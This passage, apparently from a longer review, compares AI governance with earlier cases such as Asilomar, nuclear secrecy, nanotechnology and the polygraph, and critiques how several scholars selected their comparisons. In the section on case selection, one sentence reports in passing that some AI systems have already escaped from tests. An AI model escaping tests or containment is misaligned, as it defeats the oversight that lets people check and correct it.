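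Collections of successes have the opposite bias, since people study Asilomar because it seems to have worked. The number of comparable cases also depends on the definition. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium until they can meet to sort out the issues, and counts at least two, with several other contenders. Two cases are too few for a useful success rate. AI Impacts, a research project, has a better method. It selects early efforts against a danger by how well they fit a description, and judges separately whether they succeeded. One of its cases is Szilard's patent on the nuclear chain reaction, which by 1936 he had persuaded the British War Office to keep secret.

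A Greenpeace campaigner's regret about nanotechnology is a better reason to be wary of broad fears than the fact that grey goo never appeared. World Economic Forum (2017) quotes him as saying "We probably lost ten years because of this," because he had worried about nanotechnology as a whole before working out which parts of it were dangerous. People who fear "AI" in general could easily make the same mistake.

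### How the comparative studies chose their cases

Scholars who have compared AI with earlier technologies disagree partly because they started from different cases. MIRI chose Asilomar for its reputation. Grace then judged it on six features that made AI safety work look unpromising, such as a novel danger, little concern among leading scientists, and a need to act at least fifteen years ahead. Asilomar resembled AI in several respects, but many leading biologists were worried, and about an immediate danger. Baltimore told her that participants spent little time on anything more than five years away. Both differences have shrunk since Grace made the comparison in 2015. The heads of leading AI companies now call for a slower pace, and some AI systems have already escaped from tests.

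Vermeer picked his four technologies because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them, and because they differed from one another. He concludes that the right model depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, he would borrow from nuclear control. If the risks are small, he would follow the example of the internet, which private bodies largely run by consensus. He prefers the model of genetic engineering, where trusted scientific institutions helped researchers agree on rules, if AI is dangerous but cheap to build.

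One entry in Vermeer's comparison is doubtful. He classes genetic engineering at the time of Asilomar as having no military use, and deals with synthetic biology and biological weapons separately. But the Soviet biological weapons programme used genetic engineering. If he had counted that, genetic engineering would look more like AI, and its governance would look less successful.

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study the future of innovation, compare AI with nanotechnology in an article for The Conversation about their 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They argue that nanotechnology did well because the field involved activists, policymakers and other outsiders early, and that AI development is much more exclusive. Maynard co-chaired a federal working group on nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment, so he is partly judging his own work. Nanotechnology may also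 have done well simply because most of its products were fairly safe. Their narrower claim, that people can understand a technology's implications without knowing its technical details, has better support, since the residents on the Cambridge board did so in 1976.

Aidinoff and Kaiser's selection is more informative because, besides nuclear secrecy and recombinant DNA, it includes a failure, the polygraph. John Larson developed the polygraph, or lie detector, in 1921. American courts largely kept it out of trials, but no one controlled its use elsewhere. By 1983, employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, despite little evidence that the tests worked. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough and that people outside the field must take part in regular reviews. The polygraph is better evidence for regulating products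 than for overseeing research, since the harm came from selling and using the machine. Their account of Cambridge is more relevant to AI companies. The city had stricter rules than NIH and still became a centre of the biotechnology industry, though Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, compared a whole literature with 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018. The documents were enthusiastic about codes of ethics and nervous about regulation. From research on other emerging technologies, the authors drew six lessons:

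1. Involve government, business and civil society in a balanced and open way.
2. Let the state reduce risks, help the public to take part and mediate between interests.
3. Put benefits to society first.
4. Cooperate internationally.
5. Learn from computing ethics.
6. Learn from Responsible Innovation, an approach that tries to direct research towards what society needs.

The case for the comparison is that emerging technologies share features such as novelty, fast growth and uncertain effects. But these features nearly define an emerging technology, so AI was bound to have them. Such a general similarity can support general advice about whom to consult, but it can't show whether a specific measure, such as attaching conditions to funding, would work on a company that doesn't need the funding.

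Hatz made the most systematic selection. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and reviewed 43 of them. Her main finding is that most uses of the comparison do not require AI to be much like a nuclear weapon. The comparison provides concepts for describing rivalry between states and examples of policies that failed. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered giving the atomic bomb to an international body. Her method somewhat favours this conclusion, because she excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so her review was less likely to include anyone who had looked at nuclear history and found nothing useful in it.

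Hatz also acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with different policies. The part of it most relevant to AI also keeps changing. Early studies looked at the 1940s, when physicists feared a bomb that did not yet exist, while more recent ones look at treaties, inspections and the control of materials. She suggests that AI may be developing faster than scholars can find the right precedent for it.
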